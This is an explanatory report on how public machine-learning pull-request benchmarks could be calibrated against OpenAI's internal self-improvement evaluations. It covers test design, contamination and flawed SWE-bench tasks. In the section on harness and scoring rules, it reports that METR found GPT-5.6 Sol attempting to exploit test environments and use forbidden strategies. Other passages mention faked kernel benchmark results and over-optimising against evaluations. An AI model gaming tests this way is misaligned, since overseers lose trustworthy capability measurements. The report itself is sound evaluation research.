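# Calibrating public machine-learning repository tasks against AI developers' internal research results

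## What is being compared, and why outsiders need the comparison

Companies that develop large language models test how well their models do the companies' own research engineering, such as fixing bugs in experiments, writing training code or speeding up the software that runs a finished model. They publish some of the results, usually as the percentage of tasks a model solved. Outsiders cannot repeat these tests because the code, task descriptions and checks are in private repositories.

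Outsiders can, however, give the same models tasks drawn from public machine-learning software. PyTorch, a library for building and training neural networks, and vLLM, a program for serving language models to many users at once, both have years of recorded changes that anyone can download. Much of that work looks like what engineers at an AI company do. Calibration here means using a model's score on these public tasks to estimate its score on the private ones.

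### How a pull-request test works

Software teams keep their code in a repository, a shared archive that records every change. An engineer who wants to change the code opens a pull request, which contains the proposed edits and a description of their purpose, so that colleagues can review them before they enter the main code. Each accepted pull request provides the material for a test question: the code before the change, a description of what the change was meant to do, and at least one working solution.

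OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) briefly describes an evaluation in this format, pull-request replication, on a large internal repository. OpenAI restores the code to its state before the pull request and gives the model a prompt describing the required change. The model edits the files with command-line tools and Python. Automated tests that the model cannot see then run against the modified code, and the attempt succeeds only if every test for that task passes. People wrote the prompts, tests and hints. The tests are hidden because a model that could read them could write code that passes them and does little else.

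An agent is a language model that works through a task by itself with tools of this kind. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the tools, controls how much of the earlier work remains in the model's input, and stops the run when the time or token budget runs out. The main measure is the pass rate, the share of tasks the agent solves, with one attempt per task unless stated otherwise.

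A pass rate therefore describes a model in a particular harness. OpenAI treats its own figures as a lower bound, because more prompting, further training, longer runs or a different harness might reveal abilities that its tests missed. The same is true of any public score, so when the two are compared, either might have been higher with more work on the set-up.

The internal results that developers publish mostly appear in system cards, which report a model's safety and capability tests at release. OpenAI's cards include scores on private engineering work because the company has committed to publishing the findings of its risk assessments with each frontier model.

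### Why the internal number matters

Those risk assessments follow OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for capabilities that could lead to severe harm. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which is an AI system's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI set two thresholds for self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its impact equals "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research. The sign of this would be either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

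OpenAI must put stricter security controls around a model that reaches High, and at Critical it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It treats High as the earlier warning that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and as the point by which it should have made real progress on the safety and security work that Critical would require.

In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI shortens the definition of High to the equivalent of a performant mid-career research engineer. This describes what the model can do, whereas the longer definition describes how much more staff get done with it. A capable model that researchers find tedious to supervise might therefore meet the short definition but not the long one. Neither definition is a pass rate. OpenAI uses automated tests as proxies for the High threshold and gives each an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in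 advance as a sign that the model may have reached High. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, then weighs the scores with other evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

So a public score that stands in for an internal one is a proxy for a proxy. Calibration can strengthen the link between the two scores, but deciding whether an internal score warrants a verdict of High still requires judgement.

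That verdict has recently changed. In April 2025 OpenAI found that its o3 and o4-mini models fell short of High in all three categories, and in March 2026 it ruled out High self-improvement for GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-6 Astra came closer to the indicative threshold for High but was still below it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, it scored 78.05% on a test of 41 real bugs from the company's internal experiments, which works out at 32 bugs. In November, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which names GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's first externally deployed model to meet High for self-improvement, though its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not meet it.

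The September result shows why a model's score can matter as much as its rank. A reader who knew only that Astra beat its predecessor on the debugging test could not tell which side of the threshold it was on. The reader also needed the score and the verdict, which only OpenAI could supply.

### What a public proxy would add

In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. They conclude that public evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from the companies, and they attribute the gaps to incentives. Collecting the data takes effort that companies have little reason to spend, publishing some of it would help competitors,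 and a company looking for investment may prefer figures that suit its story. The transparency rules that the European Union and California had passed by then did little about this kind of information.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how coding agents have changed the company's own research, calls for a legal duty on AI labs to track and publish such indicators. This would deal with patchy reporting, but it would not by itself let anyone check the published figures.

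Self-improvement results get less outside checking than results in the other risk categories. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI reports cyber tests by Irregular, an independent security lab, but all the self-improvement results come from OpenAI's own runs. For the Astra card, OpenAI brought in Irregular for cyber and the nonprofit SecureBio for biology, but it reports no outside evaluation in the self-improvement section. A forum post of May 2026, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, makes the same criticism of the GPT-5.5 card, in which self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators. This is not evidence that the figures are wrong, but a reader who doubts one has no outside result to compare it with.

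A public test would also allow comparisons between different companies' models. A developer can run a private test on its own models and publish how they compare with one another, but a rival cannot run that test on its own model. Anyone with access to both companies' models can give them the same tasks from the public vLLM repository.

Holding their own tasks also gives outsiders continuity. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had moved to a new suite of self-improvement tests, partly because its pull-request test was becoming saturated, meaning that the best models scored too high for the test to distinguish them. That is a sensible reason to change a test, but it interrupts the series of results for anyone following the old one. Outsiders with their own tasks can keep running the old set alongside a harder one for as long as the older models remain available.

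Tasks drawn from public repositories are vulnerable to contamination. Toner and colleagues point out that the most feasible way to build a realistic test environment is to copy a real one, and real ones are either proprietary or public. If the original is public, the model's training data may have included the code, and perhaps the solution. A model that has memorized how the PyTorch developers fixed a bug will get credit for a skill it may not have.

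Public repository tasks resemble only part of a research engineer's job. In Toner and colleagues' account, that job includes implementing experiments, monitoring them for crashes, looking for bugs and efficiency gains, building simulation environments and assembling datasets. Pull requests record only the work that ends in a code change, and an agent could be good at that work and poor at the rest, or the reverse. OpenAI found a similar spread in its own work, where it put the success rate of autonomous agents at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models. Public and internal scores therefore can't be assumed to match, and the relation between them has to be estimated from data.

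### Same order, same level, or a usable conversion

People who call a public benchmark a good stand-in for an internal test may mean that the two tests rank models in the same order, that a model gets about the same score on both, or that some rule can turn the public score into a forecast of the internal one. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

| Invented model | Public pass rate | Internal pass rate | Absolute gap |
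|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| B | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| C | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

Both tests rank C above B and B above A, so their rank agreement (the degree to which two tests order the same models alike) is perfect. But the absolute gap, the difference between a model's public and internal scores, is 10 percentage points for A and C and 25 for B.

Suppose a fourth model, D, scores 50% on the public tasks and has no internal score. A reader who trusts only the order of the scores can place D between B and C, and so expects an internal score between 15% and 50%. D is therefore probably a better research engineer than B, but a 35-point range is a poor guide to how good D is.

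A reader who assumes equal levels would put D's internal score at 50%. That assumption is false in this example, and it would mean that D tied with C on the internal test despite doing worse than C on the public one.

Similar scores would not guarantee the right order either. If three other models scored 48, 50 and 52% publicly and 52, 50 and 48% internally, no model's two scores would differ by more than 4 points, but the ranking would be reversed. An outsider could still use the public scores to estimate roughly how capable the models are, but not to tell which is best.

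A conversion is a fitted rule that predicts an internal score, with an error range, from a public one. For models A, B and C, the straight line that minimizes the squared errors is the public score minus 15 points. It predicts internal scores of 5, 25 and 45%, while the true scores are 10, 15 and 50%. For D it predicts 35%. The rule misses B by 10 points even though B was used to fit it, so the range for D should run at least from 25 to 45%. Three models are far too few to trust even that range.

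This conversion is poor because B's gap is irregular, not because of the gap's size. If all three models had scored exactly 10 points lower on the internal test, subtracting 10 would have reproduced every internal score.

The differences matter when a decision depends on the number. Suppose the developer treats 40% on its internal test as the warning line. If only the order carries over, D could be on either side of the line. If the levels are equal, D is 10 points above it. The conversion puts D just below the line, with a range that extends above it. All of these readings start from the same public score of 50%, so a claim that a benchmark "tracks" internal results is of little use until readers know which kind of tracking is meant.

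Before outsiders can apply this reasoning to an unreleased model, the developer has to publish the model's score on the public tasks or give an outside tester access. The answer would also be most useful before release, since, as Toner and colleagues note, companies often use new models for their own research before the public gets them. Such a model may well be stronger than every model in the comparison. If it scored 75% on the public tasks, rank agreement would support only the conclusion that its internal score should be above C's 50%. The fitted line would give 60%, but only by extending beyond the strongest model measured on both tests.

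A conversion fitted to one developer's internal test can at best forecast how another company's model would perform on that developer's repository. Estimating how much the model helps the company that built it, on its own code and with its own tools, would require internal results from that company.

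## Choosing the internal result to calibrate against

A conversion applies only to the internal test that supplied its data, so outsiders must choose that test before collecting public tasks to match it. The candidates below all come from OpenAI. Most are tests from its system cards, and the last is its estimate of how often agents succeed at the work its researchers give them. Measures from other developers, such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, would need the same scrutiny and their own conversions.

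### Reproducing pull requests

In its 2025 system cards OpenAI reported a test called OpenAI PRs, short for pull requests. By March 2026, in the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI was using Monorepo-Bench, which has the same format: restored code, a human-written prompt and hidden tests. (A monorepo is a single large repository that holds the code for many projects.)

OpenAI's test of whether a model can reproduce code changes is the easiest of its private tests to imitate in public, because an outsider can build the same kind of task from an accepted pull request to vLLM. The public and private scores then both measure the share of code changes reproduced, so the gap between them is easy to interpret.

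A model that passes nine of a task's ten tests gets no credit, even though an engineer might need only a few minutes to finish the job. A model can also write working code and fail because a hidden test calls a function by a name that isn't in the prompt. OpenAI's staff-written hints may prevent some of these failures, but they can also make a task easier. Outsiders would need to see a few of the prompts and hints to match the difficulty, and OpenAI's written description includes neither. It also omits the number of tasks, which readers need to estimate the score's uncertainty.

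A test like this can stay the same for years because old code and old test files don't change. But the new name may mean that the test changed too. Scores for OpenAI PRs and Monorepo-Bench belong in one series only if the tasks and grading stayed the same, or if OpenAI scored some models on both so that readers can measure the difference.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Research engineers spend much of their time working out why something broke. OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA) covers 20 such problems from OpenAI's history. They are called "OpenAI-Proof" because each took a team at the company more than a day to solve. Each also delayed a major project by at least a day, and some affected the outcome of large training runs or launches.

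The model gets an isolated computing environment with the relevant code and the records of the original run. It has to diagnose and explain the fault, which might be an unexpected drop in performance, a strange training metric or a subtle bug. A grader then has to compare the explanation with the known cause, which leaves more room for judgement than running a test file. OpenAI labels the scoring "pass@1", meaning success on a single attempt, but does not describe the grader.

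OPQA is a poor calibration target because every model in the GPT-5.4 card scores near zero on it, so one lucky diagnosis in a single run can reverse the order of two models. The best score was 8.33%, by GPT-5.2-Codex, which is an average of 1.67 problems out of 20. A single run can't produce that score if each problem counts as solved or unsolved, but five successes in 60 attempts, three per problem, would, so OpenAI probably averaged several runs.

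The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation covers similar work at a level where models do succeed. OpenAI introduced it in the GPT-5.6 card of July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra later scored 78.05% on its 41 bugs. Each bug had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. The test also includes six tasks on alignment auditing, which means checking whether a model or its training has gone wrong. The model must rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments that staff had found in real experiments, without being told what to look for.

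This description doesn't make clear whether the 41 tasks include the six auditing tasks. Astra's published percentage matches a whole number of successes out of 41 but not out of 47, so its denominator seems to be 41. The six auditing tasks would then be either among the 41 or scored separately.

OpenAI describes the task as finding and resolving bugs, but it does not explain how it checks a fix. A public version that only requires the model to name the faulty line would be easier than one that requires the repaired experiment to run and give the right result.

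OpenAI expects debugging to improve early. Debugging involves searching through a lot of information but does not require new infrastructure, so the company considers it a possible "early bellwether" for research ability. That is useful in a warning system, but debugging scores may rise before performance on other research work does.

### Why OpenAI replaced two of its tests

OpenAI dropped Monorepo-Bench and OPQA with the launch of GPT-5.6, whose full card appeared on 9 July 2026. It said that Monorepo-Bench was becoming saturated and that a review had found some OPQA problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions. OpenAI also wanted longer, more realistic tasks that newer models could attempt from start to finish.

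The two faults affect a conversion differently. If ten of the 100 tasks in a pull-request test have faulty hidden tests that reject correct code, no model can score above 90%. Three models that score 86, 88 and 89% may differ a lot on harder work, but an outsider who fits a line through their scores will get an almost flat one, which predicts about the same internal score for every stronger model. In March, OpenAI described GPT-5.4 Thinking as only slightly ahead of the comparison models on Monorepo-Bench. A test close to its ceiling would produce that result, but so would a model that was only slightly better.

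Impossible problems lower every model's score without changing the ranking, because every model fails them. If five of OPQA's 20 problems were impossible (an invented figure, since OpenAI did not publish the real one), the highest possible score would be 75%, and GPT-5.2-Codex's 8.33% would be about 11% of the solvable problems. A conversion could account for this, provided that OpenAI never repaired the set. Taken as a direct measure of ability, however, 8.33% would be too low.

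OpenAI kept the new suite for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and repeated its reasons for the change. The GPT-6.2 card of 17 November lists the self-improvement tests under two headings, evaluations used to assess High capability and additional informational assessments. The GPT-5.6 card had divided the cyber tests similarly but listed all the self-improvement tests together. The new division helps outsiders because converting public scores to a score on a test under the first heading predicts a result that OpenAI uses to decide whether a model counts as High. An informational test could track public scores perfectly and still have little bearing on that decision.

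### The rest of the 2026 suite

The suite that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 contains four tests besides research debugging, and only one of the four, KernelGen 1P, uses much private material. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two large matrices, on a specialised chip. "1P" stands for first-party, because the kernels run on OpenAI's own hardware.

| Test | What the model gets | How OpenAI scores it |
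|---|---|---|
| KernelGen 1P | A development environment for OpenAI's hardware, reference materials, and tests of correctness and speed | The kernel must be correct and faster than a baseline |
| NanoGPT | One H100 GPU and code that trains a small language model | Share of the baseline training time saved, from 0 to 1 |
| PostTrainBench Lite | An open base model, one H100 GPU, internet access and five hours | Share of the gap closed between the base model and its instruction-tuned counterpart, from 0 to 1 |
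| MLE-Bench Revised | Data and computing resources for 72 machine-learning competition problems | Percentile rank among a reference set of strong solutions |

KernelGen 1P covers work that matters a good deal to an AI company, since faster kernels make training and serving models cheaper. It has two drawbacks as a calibration target. Outsiders don't have the hardware, so a public version would have to use another chip, which models might know from years of public documentation that OpenAI's hardware lacks. The agent also receives the correctness and speed tests, so it can tune its work to them, which it couldn't do if they were hidden. OpenAI explicitly prohibits some shortcuts, including doing the calculation on the host computer instead of the chip and faking the benchmark result. In its text, OpenAI describes the results only qualitatively, saying that both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra perform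 "strongly".

The other three tests use mostly public materials, so they can't substitute for private work, but they can still help with calibration. PostTrainBench Lite pairs three small open models with four public benchmarks, for 12 combinations. If outsiders ran the same combinations and scored well below OpenAI when testing the same model, a weaker harness would be a likely cause, and they could check for that before comparing any private results.

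A straight-line conversion from an internal result to a NanoGPT or PostTrainBench Lite score could fail simply because of how those scores are scaled. The NanoGPT score is the time saved divided by the baseline time. A model that cuts training from 60 minutes to 30 gets 0.5, and one that cuts it to 15 gets 0.75, so the first doubling of speed adds 0.5 and the second adds only 0.25. The best human solution scores 0.7238, which means it trains about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. PostTrainBench Lite gives a score of 1 to any model that matches or beats the instruction-tuned reference, however large the margin.

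These differences also make a single figure for the whole suite hard to use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol beat GPT-5.5 by 16 points on OpenAI's self-improvement suite. That gain could come from a large improvement on one test or modest improvements on all of them. Unless OpenAI publishes each test's score and its weight in the overall figure, outsiders cannot choose public tasks to match.

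### How precise is a score on 41 bugs?

Astra solved 32 of the 41 research bugs, or the equivalent if OpenAI averaged several runs. If OpenAI had picked a different 41 from the same kind of experiments, the score would probably have come out a little higher or lower. The usual way to estimate by how much is to treat each bug as an independent draw from a large pool of similar bugs. The standard error of a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks is then

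√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.7805 × 0.2195 / 41) ≈ 0.065.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% range of about 13 percentage points either way, or roughly 65 to 91%. This formula is a little inaccurate for small samples with high scores. The Wilson interval, a common alternative that is more accurate near 0 and 100%, runs from about 63 to 88%.

Both ranges are probably too narrow. Several bugs may come from the same codebase or the same kind of experiment, in which case the 41 bugs carry less information than 41 independent ones. Results also vary between runs, since a model that tries the same bug twice may fix it only once. More attempts per bug would reduce that variation but would not make up for the small number of bugs. Narrowing the range to 5 points either way would take about 263 bugs at this pass rate.

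OpenAI's written account of the Astra result doesn't include the number of attempts or an error range, though the company publishes such details elsewhere in its cards. It specifies three attempts per challenge for CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, and it quotes one of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber results for GPT-5.6 Sol as 95.0% plus or minus 9.8 points. OpenAI could add similar details for research debugging with very little effort and without revealing anything about the bugs.

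How much the 13-point uncertainty matters for a conversion depends on what the conversion is meant to predict. A forecast of a new model's score on these same 41 bugs can be more precise than that, because the choice of bugs is fixed for every model. So can a comparison of two models, which are also likely to solve many of the same bugs. But if the aim is to estimate how well a model would debug OpenAI's research in general, the uncertainty from the small sample remains, however many public tasks outsiders run.

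### Success rates from real work

Besides using fixed tests, whose designers choose the tasks, OpenAI looks at the tasks its researchers actually give to agents. It describes how it estimates whether those tasks succeeded in its September 2026 report on research acceleration. An automated classifier, itself an agent, examines the coding sessions, judges the outcome, and sorts the tasks by how long a person would have taken. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome the classifier could not determine, and its chart of success over time omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. On this measure, success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 at several levels of difficulty.

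This result is closer to what people want to know than any test score. It covers real work, including work that never becomes a pull request. It is still a bad target for a conversion, mostly because researchers choose what to delegate.

Agents' overall success rate can fall even as they improve, because researchers trust better agents with harder tasks. In a made-up example, researchers give agents 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones in January. The agents succeed at 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, for an overall success rate of 68%. By July, the agents succeed at 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, so researchers now delegate 40 easy tasks and 60 hard ones. The overall rate falls to 60%.

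OpenAI's difficulty levels remove only part of this effect. A researcher with two four-hour tasks will tend to give the agent the one it seems more likely to finish. As researchers learn what agents are good at, the success rate at that level can rise without any change in the model. It can also fall if researchers become more willing to try tasks the agent may fail.

Excluding sessions with uncertain outcomes can also skew the published success rate. If 100 sessions include 60 clear successes, 20 clear failures and 20 uncertain outcomes, the published rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Long research tasks are probably harder to judge than short bug fixes, so the share of sessions excluded may vary by difficulty level.

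The two success rates also measure different things, because the internal agent had an expert nearby and the agent in a pull-request test works alone. A person intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour internal tasks from the previous six months. In a pull-request test, no researcher is there to notice that the agent has misread the problem.

Finally, a conversion needs a score for each model, but OpenAI reports these rates by month and difficulty, and researchers may have used several models over the period. The figures would be much more useful if OpenAI broke them down by model and included the number of interventions and uncertain outcomes, though researchers might still save their hardest tasks for the newest model.

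The report contains other numbers that are even further from measuring ability. By mid-August the median researcher was using over $600 of model output a day at public prices, and agents across the research organisation ran for 3.1 standard workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using a classification of AI research work from the research institute Epoch AI. The categories run from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January most of the output went into research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of the output.

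These figures show how much researchers rely on agents and for what, but they can change for reasons unrelated to the agents' skill. In August OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments because of its possible cyber capabilities. Astra had not become worse at research, but in the following week the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI calls its measurement efforts preliminary and warns that easily collected indicators, such as the amount of code, are hard to interpret.

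### What a usable target needs

The tasks and scoring have to stay the same as OpenAI adds new models, but a benchmark can change while keeping its name. In March 2026, OpenAI's MLE-Bench had 30 competitions, and a model had to win at least a bronze medal to succeed. By July it had 72 problems and a percentile score. Other changes are smaller and easier to miss. For example, between the GPT-5.6 and Astra cards, OpenAI adjusted the scoring of ExploitBench, a cyber test, and the systems that run it, which it said raised scores slightly. OpenAI also warns that comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. The safest practice is to take all the internal scores for a conversion from one card and record exactly which versions OpenAI ran, where it gives them.

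Outsiders also need to know the harness, including the time limit, the tools and how much reasoning OpenAI allowed. For one set of expert-led cyber tests, OpenAI disclosed that Astra ran in the standard harness of Codex, its coding-agent software, at the "Ultra" reasoning setting with web access and up to 64 subagents. The written description of research debugging gives no comparable details. Outsiders cannot safely assume the highest reasoning setting, because more reasoning does not always raise the score. On PostTrainBench Lite, OpenAI found that models at higher settings sometimes optimised too narrowly against the evaluation and did worse.

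The rule for scoring cheating should be considered along with the harness. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected an unusually high rate of attempts to exploit the test environment or use forbidden strategies. METR did not consider its measurement robust because the result depended so heavily on how it treated those attempts. If OpenAI gives a zero for a forbidden shortcut and an outsider gives a pass, the gap between their scores will partly reflect that difference in scoring.

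Scores on research debugging can still rise, but not by much. Astra left nine bugs unsolved and still fell short of the indicative threshold for High, so a model that reaches the threshold must leave fewer than nine. Some of the nine may turn out to be impossible, as happened with OPQA. The test will therefore have few hard cases left near the threshold, where OpenAI most needs to tell models apart.

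The number of scored models is more encouraging. OpenAI compared at least four on research debugging in the GPT-5.6 card (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra), and Astra brings the total to at least five. Scores for the two GPT-6.2 models would be especially informative, because the models fall on opposite sides of the High threshold. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists addenda for smaller releases such as GPT-6.1 Terra, and each addendum could include another internal score.

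On balance, Internal Research Debugging is the best target for forecasting new models, as long as OpenAI keeps using the 41 bugs and states its set-up. Monorepo-Bench is better for testing whether calibration works, since outsiders can copy its format closely and compare the results for older models. Because it has been retired, a conversion fitted to it cannot include models released after the change, and the saturated scores at the top deserve little weight.

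## Building a public task set that resembles the internal test

*InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest public match to Monorepo-Bench, OpenAI's retired pull-request test. Its 36 tasks use the same format and come from past pull requests to vLLM, Megatron-LM (a library for training large models across many GPUs) and verl (a library for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs). GPT-6 Sol, the best of the six models tested, solved 14 tasks (38.9%), and the weakest solved nine.

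### Turning a merged change into a task

The builder starts with changes that developers have merged into the main code. Deng and colleagues began with 21,389 pull requests merged between January 2025 and September 2026. They kept those that changed at least 1,000 lines and added tests, then selected by hand those that affected each framework's core functions. This left 36 changes, which average 1,818 lines across 17.4 files. Twenty of them need several GPUs to run.

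Changes this large are probably harder than most pull requests at an AI company, so a model could score much lower on them than on Monorepo-Bench without being any worse at OpenAI's work. InfraDev is also a poor match for Internal Research Debugging, however close it is to Monorepo-Bench in form, because it has only one bug fix, alongside 19 new features, 15 performance improvements and one reorganisation of existing code. Anyone trying to match the debugging test would need to select bug fixes, and would probably have to drop the 1,000-line minimum to find enough.

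Next, the builder restores the code to its state before the change. Git, which most software projects use to store their code, keeps the full history, so a careless copy can also contain the finished change. *TestJack* (2026), which describes a way to audit coding benchmarks, includes a prompt that forbids the auditing agent from looking for solutions in the Git history, other branches, remote copies and caches. The builder can use the same list to decide what to delete or block.

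An agent with internet access could also look up the change. Deng and colleagues forbid this in their prompt, but that works only if the agent complies. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead cuts off the network, except for a channel to the model and the grader. OpenAI's private changes aren't on the web, so internet access would raise only the public score.

Of all the builder's choices, the wording of the request affects the result most. Developers write pull request descriptions for colleagues who know the code, so they may leave out a function name that the tests need. Deng and colleagues therefore rewrote each description to state what the change must do, which files it affects, and the names and inputs of the functions that the tests call. They withheld algorithms, formulas and numerical settings. With these requests, GPT-6 Sol solved 52.6% of the 19 Megatron-LM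 tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 42.1%. With the original descriptions, neither model solved any. Some of that drop may be due to tests that Deng and colleagues added, because the developers wrote their descriptions without those tests in mind.

Hints can help even if they reveal nothing about the task. When Deng and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol general advice, such as checking every caller of a changed function, it solved ten of the Megatron-LM tasks instead of eight. With one attempt per task, a difference of two could be luck. Still, the hints in Monorepo-Bench may have raised its scores too, so it would be sensible to run part of a public set with hints at several levels of detail and see how much the pass rate changes.

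The obvious hidden tests, those the developers added with their change, can miss a lot. In 24 of InfraDev's 36 pull requests, no original test checks the numerical result of the change. In 13 of the 15 performance improvements, none checks whether the new code saves time, memory or communication, so an agent can skip the improvement and still pass.

Deng and colleagues used an agent to write wrong solutions that passed the original tests, and then to write new tests that rejected them. One verl task, for example, requires the program to send only the model weights that have changed since the last step. A wrong solution sent 65,536 entries when only 655 had changed, and a new test caught this by counting the entries sent. Across the six models, 102 of 216 attempts passed the original tests, but only 69 of those also passed the new ones. Every model's pass rate fell by 11 to 19 percentage points.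 Outsiders don't know how strict the tests in Monorepo-Bench were, so anyone building a public set should report pass rates on the original tests alone and with the new tests added.

Finally, the builder checks that the tests pass on the real change and fail on the old code. Deng and colleagues required each new test to pass on the real change three times in a row, which helps remove tests with erratic results. Each test also had to fail on a hollow version of the change, in which the new functions existed but only raised errors. These runs can also expose faults in the computing environment that would otherwise look like failures by the model. A talk summary from AI Engineer (2026) describes several saved environments that received default dates in the 1970s, which broke time-dependent tests.

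The time limit and harness can change the pass rate as much as the tasks do. InfraDev allows 2.5 hours per task. In *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026), agents tried to improve on the results of published machine-learning papers, working in the papers' repositories. With four six-hour runs per task, GPT-5 succeeded in 9.4% of runs with a standard harness and 33.9% with one that searched through many candidate solutions. The searching harness reached 49.0% with two twelve-hour runs per task. Spending limits also matter. In *PerfAgent* (2026), raising the budget from $5 to $10 per task on a code-optimisation benchmark increased the average speed-up of first submissions from about 1.7 to 2.7 times.

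InfraDev's small size limits its use for calibration. With 14 successes out of 36, the 95% confidence interval is about 16 points either way. Every model solved exactly one of the ten vLLM tasks, so those tasks don't separate the models' scores. The seven agents in *TensorBench* (2026), which draws its tasks from a compiler-based tensor framework, were much further apart, with pass rates from 22.1% to 64.8%.

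*ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) takes 54 tasks from vLLM and SGLang, another program for serving language models. It uses only speed improvements and compares the speed of each agent's result with that of the human solution, so it resembles OpenAI's kernel test more than OpenAI's pull-request test. Neither InfraDev nor ISO-Bench uses PyTorch's own repository, so anyone building a larger set could start there.

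### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

A task can pass all of these checks and still be unfair, because its tests may reject correct solutions that differ from the real change. The best evidence of this comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built in much the same way from 12 open-source Python repositories. It uses the original problem reports as requests and the tests from the original pull requests as hidden tests.

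In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three experts per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

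The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI looked at, which were ones that o3 struggled with. That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had very little room to measure further improvement.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the original solution that the request didn't specify. One request asked for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to use type hints in its diagrams. The tests imported a function named get_annotation, which the request never mentioned, so any solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the request didn't describe. A pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three bugs, but the task described only one. Models often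 fixed that bug but failed because the tests also covered the other two. Another 5.1% of the problems had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents supervised by a researcher found 200 of them to be broken, or 27.4% of the public set. A separate review, with five software engineers on each task, found 249, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the true share could be higher.

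Some of the faults in SWE-bench Pro make tasks too easy. OpenAI found overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading requests, but also tests that checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers found this last fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents found it in 4.1%.

The best score on the 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must be passing some broken ones. Weak tests could account for 4.1 of the 7.7 percentage points above 72.6%. The rest probably came from models that guessed the unstated requirements, inferred them from the surrounding code, or had memorized them.

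| Fault | Effect on the public pass rate | Which models it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require unstated details | Lowers it | Models that solve the problem in their own way |
| Request omits or contradicts a requirement | Lowers it | Models that cannot guess or recall what the original developers did |
| Tests check too little | Raises it | Models that often produce incomplete solutions |
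| Environment breaks a test | Lowers it | All models, if the fault is permanent |
| Training data included the solution | Raises it | Models trained after the solution became public |

Even faults that affect all models alike can shrink the differences between their scores. Suppose a set of 100 tasks includes ten whose tests reject every solution and ten whose tests accept half of the wrong ones. A model that can do 60% of the tasks would lose 6 points on the impossible tasks and gain 2 on the lenient ones, for a score of 56%. A model that can do 80% would lose 8 and gain 1, for a score of 73%. The difference between them falls from 20 points to 17. A conversion can correct for that, because the distortion depends only on ability, but not for extra points that one model gets because its training data contained the answers.

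### Solutions that models have already seen

OpenAI first noticed this problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, edit_only, that wasn't explicitly specified in the request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the idea that Django, the web framework used in the task, might have added such a parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the 500-task benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

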